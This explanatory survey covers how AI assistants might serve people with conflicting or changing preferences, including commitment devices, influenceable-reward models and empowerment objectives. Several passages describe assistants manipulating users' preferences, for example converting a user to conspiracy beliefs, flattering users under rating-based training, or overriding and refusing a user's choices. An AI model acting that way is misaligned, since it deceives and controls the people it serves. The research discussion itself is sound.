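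*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) addresses an assistant that knows neither what a person wants nor how she errs. A saver who sells in every crash might want to sell and act on that preference, or she might want to hold and reliably do the opposite. Both accounts predict the same sales, and preferring the simpler one does not solve the problem. The assistant therefore needs an assumption from outside the record, such as that she judges better when calm. Her own statement that she panics can support that assumption, but only if the assistant already trusts what she says when calm more than what she says during a crash.

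### Asking for fewer options

In an ordinary decision model, an extra option can't make a person worse off, because she can ignore it. A request to remove an option makes sense only if having it makes her worse off. Economists call an arrangement that removes or penalises a future option a commitment device. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) gives the everyday examples of keeping no junk food at home and leaving credit cards behind on a trip to a casino.

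Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) models this by looking at how a person ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which she will choose later. As *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) puts it, a smaller menu can be valuable because it protects her from temptation. In the standard form of the model, each option x has a value u(x), which is how good she considers it in advance, and a temptation v(x):

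value of a menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are taken over the options on the menu. The person picks the option with the highest sum of value and temptation, and her utility falls by the amount of temptation she resists.

Let holding have u = 0 and v = 0, and selling have u = −2, its score in March. If the temptation to sell (v) is 1, she holds, because −2 + 1 is below 0. The menu with both options is still worth only −1, because resisting temptation lowers its value by 1. If the temptation is 3, she sells and the menu is worth −2. A menu with only holding is worth 0 in both cases. An assistant that looked only at her orders would see no problem in the milder case, because she never sells, but she would still benefit from a lock.

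People can want fewer options for reasons other than temptation. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* also cites work on people who avoid large menus because they expect to regret what they turned down. An assistant told "do not let me sell" should not assume that the person has a self-control problem.

Willingness to pay is stronger evidence of present bias. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that a sophisticated present-biased person, who knows about her bias, may pay to make her own payoffs strictly worse. In its example, a fixed charge for finishing a task makes finishing too early less tempting, so she waits for a better opportunity. A person who believes she is time-consistent would never pay to face such a charge. Not paying is weak evidence that a person is time-consistent, because a naive person, who is unaware of her bias, won't pay either, and she needs the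 protection more.

### How much does self-knowledge help?

The effect of conflicting preferences depends on whether the person faces costs or rewards, according to Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan's *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016). They represent a task as a network of steps from a start to a goal. At each point, the person multiplies the cost or reward of the next step by a present-bias factor, b, and counts everything after that at its true value.

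Foresight protects her when the task takes effort. Suppose b is 2 and a report takes 1 unit of effort to write on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. A naive person puts it off on Thursday, because today's work feels like 2 and she expects to do it on Friday for 1.5. On Friday it feels like 3, so she puts it off again and spends 2.25 on Saturday. A sophisticated person foresees on Thursday that she would put it off again on Friday, so she compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report that day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person never spends more than b times the least possible effort, while a naive person's effort can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

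A person who overestimates her bias is also fairly safe. If she believes it is b′, her total cost is at most b′ times the lowest possible. If she underestimates it, even slightly, her cost in the worst case is again exponentially higher than the lowest possible.

When a task offers rewards, a person who foresees her own future choices can end up with much less. Suppose the saver owns a bond that she can cash on one of five dates, for 1, 1.9, 3.6, 6.9 or 13. With b = 2, she would cash it on the fourth date, because 6.9 now feels like 13.8. If she foresees this on the third date, she cashes the bond then, because 3.6 now feels like 7.2 and she expects only 6.9 from waiting. The same reasoning applies on the second and first dates, so she cashes it on the first date for 1. A naive saver always believes that she will wait for the 13, so she holds the bond until the fourth date, when she takes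 6.9. In any such task, a naive person collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward.

A very small commitment fixes this problem. If the assistant refuses to cash the bond on the fourth date only, the saver compares 7.2 with 13 on the third date and waits. She also waits on the earlier dates, so she gets the full 13. The single refusal changes her choices on dates when she is still free to cash the bond.

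Kleinberg and colleagues study three such devices. Paying in advance to raise later rewards helps in the bond example, but leaves exponential losses in some tasks. Adding shortcuts, such as the option to commit at once to the last date, guarantees a sophisticated person at least 1/(bn) of the best reward in a task with n points. Deleting steps has a weaker guarantee. For any k above 2, if n exceeds b, deleting some set of at most a fraction 2/k of the steps leaves her with at least 1/nᵏ of the best reward. These are worst-case guarantees. Whoever picks the deletions has to know the whole task and every reward, so an assistant that misjudged the bond could delete the wrong date.

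### An assistant she can overrule

A complete lock is not the only way to carry out her request. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, require that the assistant never take an option away from the person. At each step the assistant proposes an action, and the person either allows it or overrides it with her own, at some cost in effort. They assume that she expects the assistant to agree with her from the next step on. She then overrides exactly when

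value of her preferred action − value of the proposed action > cost of overriding

Both values reflect her judgment at that moment, including its bias. In the crash, the assistant proposes to hold. She values selling 1 point more than holding, so a sale procedure would stop her if its inconvenience to her were slightly more than 1 point. If an emergency made selling worth 20 points to her, she would go through with it. But the same procedure would also stop a sale that was better for her than holding by only half a point.

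Çelikok and colleagues tested the model on a version of the town with the donut store, in which the assistant now drives the car. The simulated person discounts hyperbolically, and the assistant has to learn how steeply she discounts and how much she dislikes overriding it. When that dislike was set to 0.2 or less, she always overrode the assistant and stopped for a donut. When it was above 0.4, the assistant could drive her straight past the store. Between those values, she overrode the assistant when it tried the direct route. It then switched to a detour that was two steps longer but stayed away from the store, which she accepted.

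This is gentler than refusing, and it keeps her informed, since she sees each proposal before it is carried out. But the researchers decided which self counts when they chose to score the results by the undiscounted total, so the assistant sided with the planner by design. The study also had no human participants, and a real passenger who noticed her car avoiding doughnut shops might object to the detour itself.

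The person's overrides can also correct the assistant. In another simulation, the person and the assistant disagreed about how often actions fail. When she was right and the assistant was wrong, it learned from her interventions and soon performed almost as well as she would have alone. If the assistant has locked her out of selling, she can't correct it this way.

### When the person has changed

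So far the saver has had the same values in March and October, but her values could also change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. They ask which Alice the assistant should serve, and what happens if its own behaviour affects the answer.

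Their model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has states, actions and a set of reward parameters, as before, but θ can now change from step to step:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability of the next state and the next θ, given the present ones and the assistant's action a. θ stands for anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her beliefs, moods and values. Each θ has its own reward function over the same events. If no policy is best under every θ she could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

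The main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. He initially scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further exposure at +100. An assistant that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. Before his conversion, Bob would have wanted no exposure.

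Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the assistant should maximise.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for everything | Ignores her earlier objections, so any influence that wins her over pays |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for everything | Locks in old values and can leave her miserable |
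| Natural-shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping her improve her values, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided her values develop as they would have without the assistant | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the present step only | Can still influence her, and makes the assistant less capable |
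| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose it, and can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every θ she could reach; each must rate the result at least as good as the assistant doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

The initial-reward notion fails even though an assistant that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps him writing, even though he hates every step once he has started.

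Shortening the assistant's planning horizon does not solve the problem either. An assistant that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait that pleases a reader now and loses her trust later, because it does not account for later effects. A longer horizon lets the assistant account for that loss but also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile.

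Some existing methods resemble these notions. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow real-time reward. Training a language model on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why such models flatter their users.

Suppose the saver valued growth in March but values security by October, and now wants to leave the risky fund for good. An assistant that follows initial reward keeps refusing to sell. One that follows final reward sells if she ends up endorsing the sale, but it would score equally well by persuading her to enjoy the risk. Under ParetoUD, the assistant cannot block the sale, because her October self would be worse off than if it had done nothing. It also cannot urge her to sell, because her March self would object. The assistant therefore does little harm, but it does not do what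 she asked in March.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either add value only where every self agrees or judge which influence is acceptable. They use deliberately simple examples and assume that the assistant already knows every θ and how it changes. Real assistants know less, which makes the choice harder. The model also cannot directly represent a preference about one's own preferences. When she says "Do not let me sell", for example, she is telling the assistant how to treat a wish she does not yet have.

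### Telling a lapse from a change of mind

New information is the clearest sign of a change of mind. A saver who wants to sell because she has lost her job has a reason to abandon her plan. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* distinguishes two kinds of people who give the future little weight. Those who know they are tempted want to bind themselves, while those who are uncertain about the future want to stay flexible so they can respond to what they learn. A saver who asks for a lock with exceptions may have both concerns.

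Timing also helps identify a lapse, which occurs when the temptation is close. The assistant can therefore ask her to decide about a later sale. Suppose every order to sell during a crash takes effect a week later. The relief and the cost are then both in the future, so even on the day of the crash the sale scores (6 − 10)/2 = −2, and she does not place the order. If she has lost her job and the money is worth 12 to her instead of 6, the delayed sale scores (12 − 10)/2 = +1, and she places it.

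The delay has its own drawback, which is serious if her rent is due tomorrow. It also doesn't help if she feels relieved as soon as she places the order, since the 6 then counts in full again, or if the panic lasts for months. A saver who repeats her order every day for a week might have changed her mind or been frightened all week.

The assistant should also consider whether it caused the change. Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. If the assistant has sent her alarming headlines every morning since September, her wish to sell is weaker evidence of what she would want after calm reflection. The comparison is hard to make in practice because nobody can observe how her preferences would have developed without the headlines.

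Even complete answers to these questions would not settle whether an assistant has misled a person or helped them grow. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe both cases, and that readers' verdicts change with the story. The saver can help with this judgement. When she makes the request in March, the assistant can ask her what should count as a change of mind, such as losing her job or giving the same order again a month later.

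## Can an assistant widen options instead of guessing goals?

An assistant that can't tell what a person wants, or which of her changing wants to serve, can still help make sure she can get it. It could give her access to more funds, carry out her orders reliably, and keep her money out of contracts she can't leave. To do this, it has to know what she can bring about, but it doesn't need to estimate θ.

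Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, proposed a way to measure what someone can bring about. They were studying organisms and robots, and wanted a quantity worth pursuing in any environment, before there is a particular task. They observed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account all give their owner more options. Their measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry, through the environment, to what the agent later perceives:

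empowerment in state s = max over P(A) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

A is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent perceives after the last one. H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty, in bits, that Fern and Tadepalli applied to goals. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who doesn't know what the agent did, and the second is how uncertain it remains to someone who does. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the actions determine the outcome. P(A) is a rule for choosing actions at random, and the formula uses the rule that makes this difference largest. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information that a telephone line can carry. Here the actions are the message and the environment is the line.

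The random rule only measures what the agent could do, and nobody has to follow it. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) explain that an agent that maximises its own empowerment might prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it would not jump, because it would have few options at the bottom.

### Bits of control over her savings

Suppose the saver makes three monthly deposits of 200 dollars, each of which must go entirely into one of two funds. Ignoring gains and losses, there are eight series of orders but only four results, since she ends up with 0, 200, 400 or 600 dollars in the risky fund. If she picks each result with probability 1/4, the result has an entropy of 2 bits, and someone who knows her orders has no uncertainty about it. Her empowerment is therefore 2 bits. In general, someone who can reliably choose among N distinguishable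 outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ N.

Her request, "from now on, you decide", changes this number in a way that depends on the terms.

| Arrangement | Outcomes she can reliably choose among | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| She places the orders herself | 4 | 2 bits |
| Irrevocable takeover, with everything in the safe fund | 1 | 0 bits |
| Revocable assistant that carries out any of eight choices | 8 | 3 bits |
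| Assistant that buys the safe fund, and that she can dismiss at a month's notice | 3 | 1.6 bits |

The irrevocable takeover scores 0 however well the investments perform. It would also score 0 if the assistant changed funds every month, because nothing she did would affect which one it picked. The third arrangement scores 3 bits because she can get any of the eight results by asking, including those she can't easily get alone, such as a split deposit. With a month's notice, the first deposit goes into the safe fund whatever she does, so she controls only the other two. An assistant that maximises her empowerment would therefore refuse the irrevocable version of her request and accept the version that adds choices, without considering what the request reveals about what she wants.

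Empowerment depends on reliability as well as the number of choices. If the app carried out her choice among the four results with probability 0.9 and otherwise produced one of the other three at random, her empowerment would fall from 2 bits to 1.37. Klyubin and colleagues also count only effects that the agent can perceive, so a choice whose effects she can't perceive adds nothing to her empowerment.

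The modeller chooses the number of steps, n. Her empowerment grows only logarithmically with n, so the 13 different results she could reach over twelve months amount to only 3.7 bits. Klyubin and colleagues report the same slow growth in simple grid worlds, with a jump whenever the horizon becomes long enough to reach something that opens new possibilities, such as an object the agent can move. Her empowerment might jump similarly once the horizon included the month in which she could afford a house. A short horizon can also make a temporary loss of control look total. If dismissing the assistant took three months, her empowerment would be 0 over the next three months but above 0 over a year.

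### Why options could stand in for unknown goals

In 1979 the economist David Kreps gave an account of why people pay to keep options open, which he called a preference for flexibility. Someone who has to choose a menu today, and will choose from it later, may not know what she will want by then. She values the menu M at

value of M = Σ over θ of P(θ) × max over x in M of U(x, θ)

To value a menu, the saver finds the value of its best option under each want she might turn out to have, then averages those values. Suppose she will learn next month whether her θ is 1 or 2, and considers both equally likely. A menu with only the safe fund is worth 1 to her, and a menu with only the risky fund is worth 0. A menu with both is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so the flexibility adds 1.5 to the value of the safe fund alone. A truthful answer to the assistant's question was worth exactly the same amount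 for a single order, because in both cases someone who knows θ can use that knowledge.

Kreps proved that a person who ranks menus consistently behaves as if she used such a formula, provided two conditions hold. First, adding options must never make a menu worse for her. Second, if adding some options to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu must also gain her nothing. A saver who asks her assistant not to let her sell in a crash breaks the first condition, so this argument for wider options does not apply to her.

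The formula also applies when the assistant doesn't know θ. Suppose there are N possible outcomes, the person wants exactly one of them, and the assistant considers each equally likely. If getting that outcome is worth 1 to her and any other is worth 0, a menu of k outcomes has an expected value of k/N. Her empowerment is log₂ k. Both numbers rise with k, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment also maximises her expected reward, without inferring which outcome she wants.

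Once some outcomes are more likely to matter than others, the two measures differ. A third fund that is worse than the safe one under every θ adds nothing to the value of her menu, but it raises her empowerment for a single order from 1 bit to 1.6. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that high capacity need not serve any goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures power by the range of goals a person could attain.

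### Salge and Polani's proposal for robots

Klyubin and colleagues had each agent increase its own empowerment. Salge and Polani asked what a robot would do if it also tried to increase a person's. They wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself. Robots struggle to apply words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani replaced the laws with three channel capacities:

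- from the robot's actions to the robot's sensors, which gives it a reason to keep itself working;
- from the person's actions to the person's senses, which gives it a reason to protect her and stay out of her way;
- from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which gives it a reason to stay where she can influence it and to respond predictably.

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. Her empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because she can then walk past. When the robot stands right beside her, it restricts her movement and her empowerment falls. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore shield her from the laser and otherwise keep its distance, without being told to do either. Blocking the beam would not raise her empowerment until she was close enough to pass within the time horizon.

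Another simulation has a safety mechanism that shuts the robot down when a person comes too near. The robot's own empowerment drops around her because she can switch it off, so a robot that maximised only this quantity would avoid people. The third capacity instead favours staying near her, since it is highest at the edge of the shutdown zone, where she can decide by a small movement whether the robot runs. Salge and Polani point out that control over something the two share is limited, because whatever one of them fully controls, the other does not control at all. For example, if the saver's orders fully determine the choice of fund, the assistant has no control over it, and after an irrevocable takeover the saver has none.

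They also describe an earlier experiment with a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game, which maximised a weighted sum of such capacities. When two enemies threatened both the companion and the player, the companion moved out of danger, then killed the enemy that threatened the player, and finally defended itself, although nobody had programmed that sequence.

These are small simulations, and Salge and Polani offer their measures as rules of thumb to accompany a robot's main task, not as a complete ethics. The robot must recognise the person and model what she can do and perceive. They consider the time horizon a critical limit. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead might stop a bullet, but it would reject any restriction whose benefits come later, such as an environmental law. A savings assistant with a three-month horizon would reject a five-year bond for the same reason, even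 if the bond would pay for the house.

### AvE: adding empowerment to a reward

Calculating a channel capacity exactly becomes very slow as the number of actions, states and steps grows. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", looked for a version fast enough to train an assistant while a real person was using it. Their assistant learns by trial and error to maximise

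R = R_original + c × (the person's empowerment)

R_original covers the assistant's other objectives, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. In one illustration, a person is in a corridor full of heavy objects. An assistant that knew where she was going could carry her there, while one that increases her empowerment clears a path and lets her walk. In another, a robot controls four doors. It opens only two, because the third is too small for her and the fourth leads to a place she can already reach.

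They first tested this on a simulated person trapped by blocks on a grid. The assistant could free her by moving the blocks. They compared this assistant with others that inferred her goal from her movements, running 100 trials with random goals for each starting position.

| Assistant | Person freed from a corner reaches her goal | Person freed from the centre reaches her goal |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
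| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 100% |

The inferring assistants failed by putting a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed. But when the short list of goals was correct, she needed an average of 2.6 steps from the centre with inference, against 4.8 with the empowerment assistant. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is the better method when the assistant has a short and correct list of goals. If a user is known to be choosing between two funds for a house, the assistant has something close to such a list.

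On this grid they could estimate empowerment by counting the distinct end positions in 1,000 random simulated runs. In a continuous world almost every end position is distinct, so they used the variance of the end positions instead. The variance is quick to compute, but using it assumes that chance adds the same amount of variation everywhere. That assumption fails badly for savings, where one month in the risky fund gives a variance of 384 in dollars squared, all of it due to the market. The variance would be just as high after an irrevocable takeover, even though her empowerment would then be 0.

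The user test used Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a marked site with three thrusters. A computer copilot could override the player's inputs when it rated them bad enough. It received the player's last 20 inputs but not the site's location. Twenty people made 50 attempts with an ordinary copilot and 50 with one whose reward included the variance term. The order varied, and the players did not know how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the other, a clearly significant difference. The copilot with the variance term had learned to keep the craft slow and stable, although no one had specified that behavior.

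This is good evidence that the added term helps people control an unstable machine, but weaker evidence that an assistant can do without goals. Both copilots earned rewards for landing on the right site, so the term only supplemented that goal. The variance also described where the craft could go, and the player and the copilot both controlled the craft. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the new copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Some said the extra stability reduced their control of the side thrusters. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and just hovered.

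### Effective empowerment

Like the original measure, the variance in AvE describes what could happen under random actions, not what a particular person is likely to do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with effective empowerment, which measures how much her actions influence the future given how she and the assistant actually behave:

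effective empowerment = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

I is mutual information, aₜ is her action at step t, and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. Here the discount factor γ also sets how far ahead that time tends to be. The formula has no maximum over P(A), so an assistant can estimate its value from records of what she did.

The change makes a large difference for a person who has delegated. Suppose the saver hands over her orders, can take them back on any day, and never does. Her capacity is still 2 or 3 bits, because she could step in. Her effective empowerment is 0, because she always does nothing, and an action that never varies carries no information. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would therefore have a reason to hand some orders back to her, even though she had asked it to decide. A woman who delegated nothing but bought the safe fund every month would also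 score 0.

Later writers have sometimes conflated the two measures. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, where the agent with a key has more of it even if she chooses not to leave. Under Myers and colleagues' definitions, however, the key increases her capacity but adds nothing to her effective empowerment if she never uses it.

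To estimate the quantity, Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns by telling real pairs from false ones. The system records many moments, each with the state, both parties' actions and a state that followed some time later. For each moment, one part of the network has to pick the later state that really followed from a batch that includes later states from other moments. A second part gets the same task without being told the person's action. The first part does better to the extent that her action mattered. Once both are well trained, the difference between their scores is, apart from a constant,

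log [ P(later state | state, her action) / P(later state | state) ]

The assistant receives this number as its reward and learns by trial and error to increase it. In the savings example, suppose she orders each fund half the time. If the assistant carries out her orders, knowing the order doubles the probability of the result that follows, from 0.5 to 1, so the reward is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the assistant buys the safe fund whatever she orders, knowing her order doesn't change the probability of the result, so the reward is 0.

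### A theorem linking empowerment to reward

An assistant could give a person a great deal of influence without making her better off. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, influence does guarantee some reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the average total reward the person obtains while working with the assistant, β is her reliability in the noisily rational formula, and e is about 2.718. If β equalled e, an effective empowerment of 0.04 would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.2, and 0.25 would guarantee at least 0.5. The theorem needs these assumptions:

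- She is noisily rational, with some β above zero, and takes the assistant's behaviour into account.
- Her reward function is a random draw from a uniform distribution, so that no state is more likely than another to be the one she values.
- Under some pair of policies, every state can eventually occur.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1.
- Rewards are scaled so that J lies between 0 and 1.
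- The measure of influence takes the whole history of states and her past actions as known.

The proof has two steps. First, over a long enough horizon, the person's actions can't give an observer more information about the distant future than about her reward function. Second, because she is noisily rational, the observer learns little about her reward function from her actions unless some of her options are much better for her than others. So if an observer can learn a lot about the future from her actions, she must have valuable options within reach.

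This guarantee is limited because J is an average over all possible reward functions, so the theorem doesn't cover one particular woman saving for a house. Under the uniform distribution, losing all her money is as likely to be her aim as buying the house. Myers and colleagues say that for other distributions the objective would need a correction term favouring states people are more likely to want, so the assistant would again need to learn some of what people want. The theorem also sets only a lower limit on reward. An assistant that raises her empowerment raises that limit, but her actual reward could fall as long as it stays above the limit.

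The assumption that every state can be reached matters most for her request. The proof relies on it for the claim that the distant future does not depend on the present state. An irrevocable takeover shapes everything after it, so the guarantee does not cover the choice to accept or refuse one.

In simulations, the method handled harder tasks than AvE. On the grid with blocks, the two did about equally well with two blocks, but with more blocks AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested both methods on Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, a random one 69, one that inferred rewards 39 and AvE 5. The random assistant's higher score suggests that the last two got in the cook's way, so this comparison is a poor test of what goal inference can do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where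 all scores were low, the new assistant scored 8.4 and the random one 6.0. There the new assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead gave the cook's actions more effect, whether or not it was the quickest way to finish a dish. The cook was a program, and Myers and colleagues list the lack of tests with real people as a limitation.

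### Completing only what is predictable

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) later included tests with people and applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often complete the obvious lines correctly but then continue past a point where the programmer had a decision to make, so she has to fix the result.

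The method, called Empower, rests on the idea that writing predictable text gives a person little influence, because anyone could have guessed what she would write. The assistant should therefore write that text for her and stop where guessing becomes hard. To train it, Ellis and colleagues took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to judge how predictable the rest was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

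−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

A threshold η of 0.32 requires the whole continuation to have a probability of at least 80 percent, while an η of 4 requires only about 6 percent. The judging model was not given the problem the program was meant to solve, so a line could not count as obvious merely because the task required it. Training needed no user ratings or estimates of users' goals.

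The unpredictability of a person's next word is only loosely linked to effective empowerment, because it sets only an upper limit on how much information the word can give about the future. Predictable words therefore have little influence, as the method requires, but unpredictable words may also have little. For example, an arbitrary variable name is hard to guess but has almost no effect on what follows.

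In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions from one of three small language models and adding its own code. When Gemma-3-27B played the programmer, it solved 17 to 18 percent of the problems with each Empower assistant and 7 to 10 percent with the best alternative. When Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, the advantage ranged from 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, to 11. The 2025 abstract claims an average improvement of 192 percent over a baseline. That is close to the increase from 9.7 percent of problems solved with a model trained to copy the next 20 tokens (short pieces of text) to 28.2 percent with the Empower version of the same model. Compared with that model without any extra training, which reached 17.0 percent, the improvement is 66 percent. The abstract of the ICML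 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports only the results with people.

Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, with η set to 4. The other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

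| Measure | Empower | Untrained model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% | 0.015 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 | 0.012 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (78 percent) preferred Empower. If people had no preference, 14 or more would choose Empower 1.5 percent of the time, which is the reported p-value. A test that allowed for a preference in either direction would give 3.1 percent. The result is compatible with anything from 52 to 94 percent of similar programmers preferring Empower, so it supports the claim that a majority would, but gives only a rough idea of how large that majority is.

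Empower's acceptance rate was 1.9 percentage points higher than the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31 percent. The p-value for this difference is very small, close to what a test would give if it treated all 9,700 or so suggestions as independent. Suggestions to the same person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than such a small p-value would normally indicate. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so each participant accepted fewer from it on average, around 17 compared with 21.

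Its suggestions were also about half as long. People may have liked it because it stopped where they had a choice to make, or because it interrupted them less. Telling which would require a comparison with an equally brief assistant. Before using either assistant, participants had spent 25 minutes on the same problem and knew much of what they wanted to type, which suits an assistant that completes the predictable parts. The study did not measure how much influence participants had over the finished program.

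Ellis and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to assistants that act, by taking a step automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. Suppose a savings assistant predicts with 97 percent confidence that the saver will invest 200 dollars this month and, if she does, with 60 percent confidence that she will pick the safe fund. With the 80 percent threshold, it would prepare the transfer but leave the fund blank, because its confidence in both steps together is 0.97 × 0.6, or 0.58. If she had picked the safe fund regularly enough to raise the 60 percent to 95, the combined confidence would be 0.92 and the assistant would fill in the fund as well. The threshold depends on how predictable a decision is, not on how much it matters to her, so the assistant could fill in the most important choice she makes all month. She can change the fund if she reads each order before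 it goes out, but if she has said "from now on, you decide" and stopped looking, the assistant will keep buying the fund she used to buy.

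## Where does maximising options go wrong?

Some defenders of assistants that widen options think an assistant needs almost no objective beyond the person's empowerment. They argue that money, health, knowledge and good standing help with nearly any aim, so an assistant that plans decades ahead should take much the same early steps whether the saver eventually wants a house, a business or an early retirement. The assistant therefore doesn't need a detailed account of her values, and it avoids holding her to values she may later outgrow.

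This argument covers the years when she gathers resources, but less of what happens when she uses them, chooses badly or shares them with other people.

### Using options up

Suppose the saver has the deposit for a house and could put the money to any of eight uses. Her empowerment over those uses is 3 bits, and after she buys the house it is 0. An assistant that maximised only her empowerment would advise her to wait every year, and if it controlled the account it would refuse to pay. A tourist who boards a submarine and a protester who ties himself to a tree also give up options on purpose. The copilot from Du and colleagues showed a version of this problem when it hovered instead of landing.

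Defenders reply that the copilot hovered because the game was short. With limited fuel and a longer horizon, it would have to land to keep any options. That is plausible for a spacecraft, but she doesn't use up money by keeping it, so a longer horizon could make the assistant even more reluctant to let her spend it.

Defenders of empowerment also point out that much spending exchanges one kind of power for another. A dinner with friends costs money and earns goodwill, and a house gives the person somewhere to live and something to sell. An expensive meal eaten alone is harder to explain this way, and defenders concede that some spending is purely for pleasure. They would have the assistant learn what she enjoys in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. This design is sensible, but it requires the assistant to infer some of her preferences, which empowerment was supposed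 to avoid. Someone also has to decide where the short term ends. The assistant will reject a five-year bond if the horizon is too short and hoard money if the horizon is too long.

Some choices, such as assisted dying, which several countries allow, give up every later option. Such a choice cannot raise a person's empowerment over any time horizon. Defenders of maximising options answer that a good assistant would relieve the suffering behind the wish to die, which would be better where it is possible.

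Critics also worry that the assistant might change what she wants. If it could make her want only to accumulate money, she would never use up her options. Defenders answer that an assistant capable of this would find it easier to earn the money for her. But it could do both, and both would raise its score if it predicts that a thrifty woman will have more options next year than one who buys a house. Effective empowerment has a similar flaw. A woman who buys the safe fund every month scores 0, so the assistant would gain by persuading her to vary her orders.

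### Options she cannot use

Empowerment rises even when the assistant adds outcomes nobody wants, as with the third fund that was worse than the safe one under every θ. Halving the fee on a fund she uses would not raise empowerment at all. Useless funds do her no harm if she can ignore them without any effort, but the assistant could have used the time it spent adding them to help her.

Empowerment also counts influence that a person can't steer. Imagine an app with four buttons and a secret code that determines which button produces which of four results. Her choice of button determines the result, so her empowerment is 2 bits, yet she has only a one in four chance of getting the result she wants. Critics describe an extreme version in which a machine encrypts everything a person does and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe.

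### Mistakes and requested limits

Parents fence off staircases, electricians cover live wires and governments restrict dangerous drugs, and each precaution removes an option. Under the original definition, removing an action can never raise a person's empowerment at that moment, because the formula already uses the best rule for choosing actions, and that rule could have avoided the harmful one. The formula therefore shows no gain from a stair fence, because it treats the child as able to choose not to fall.

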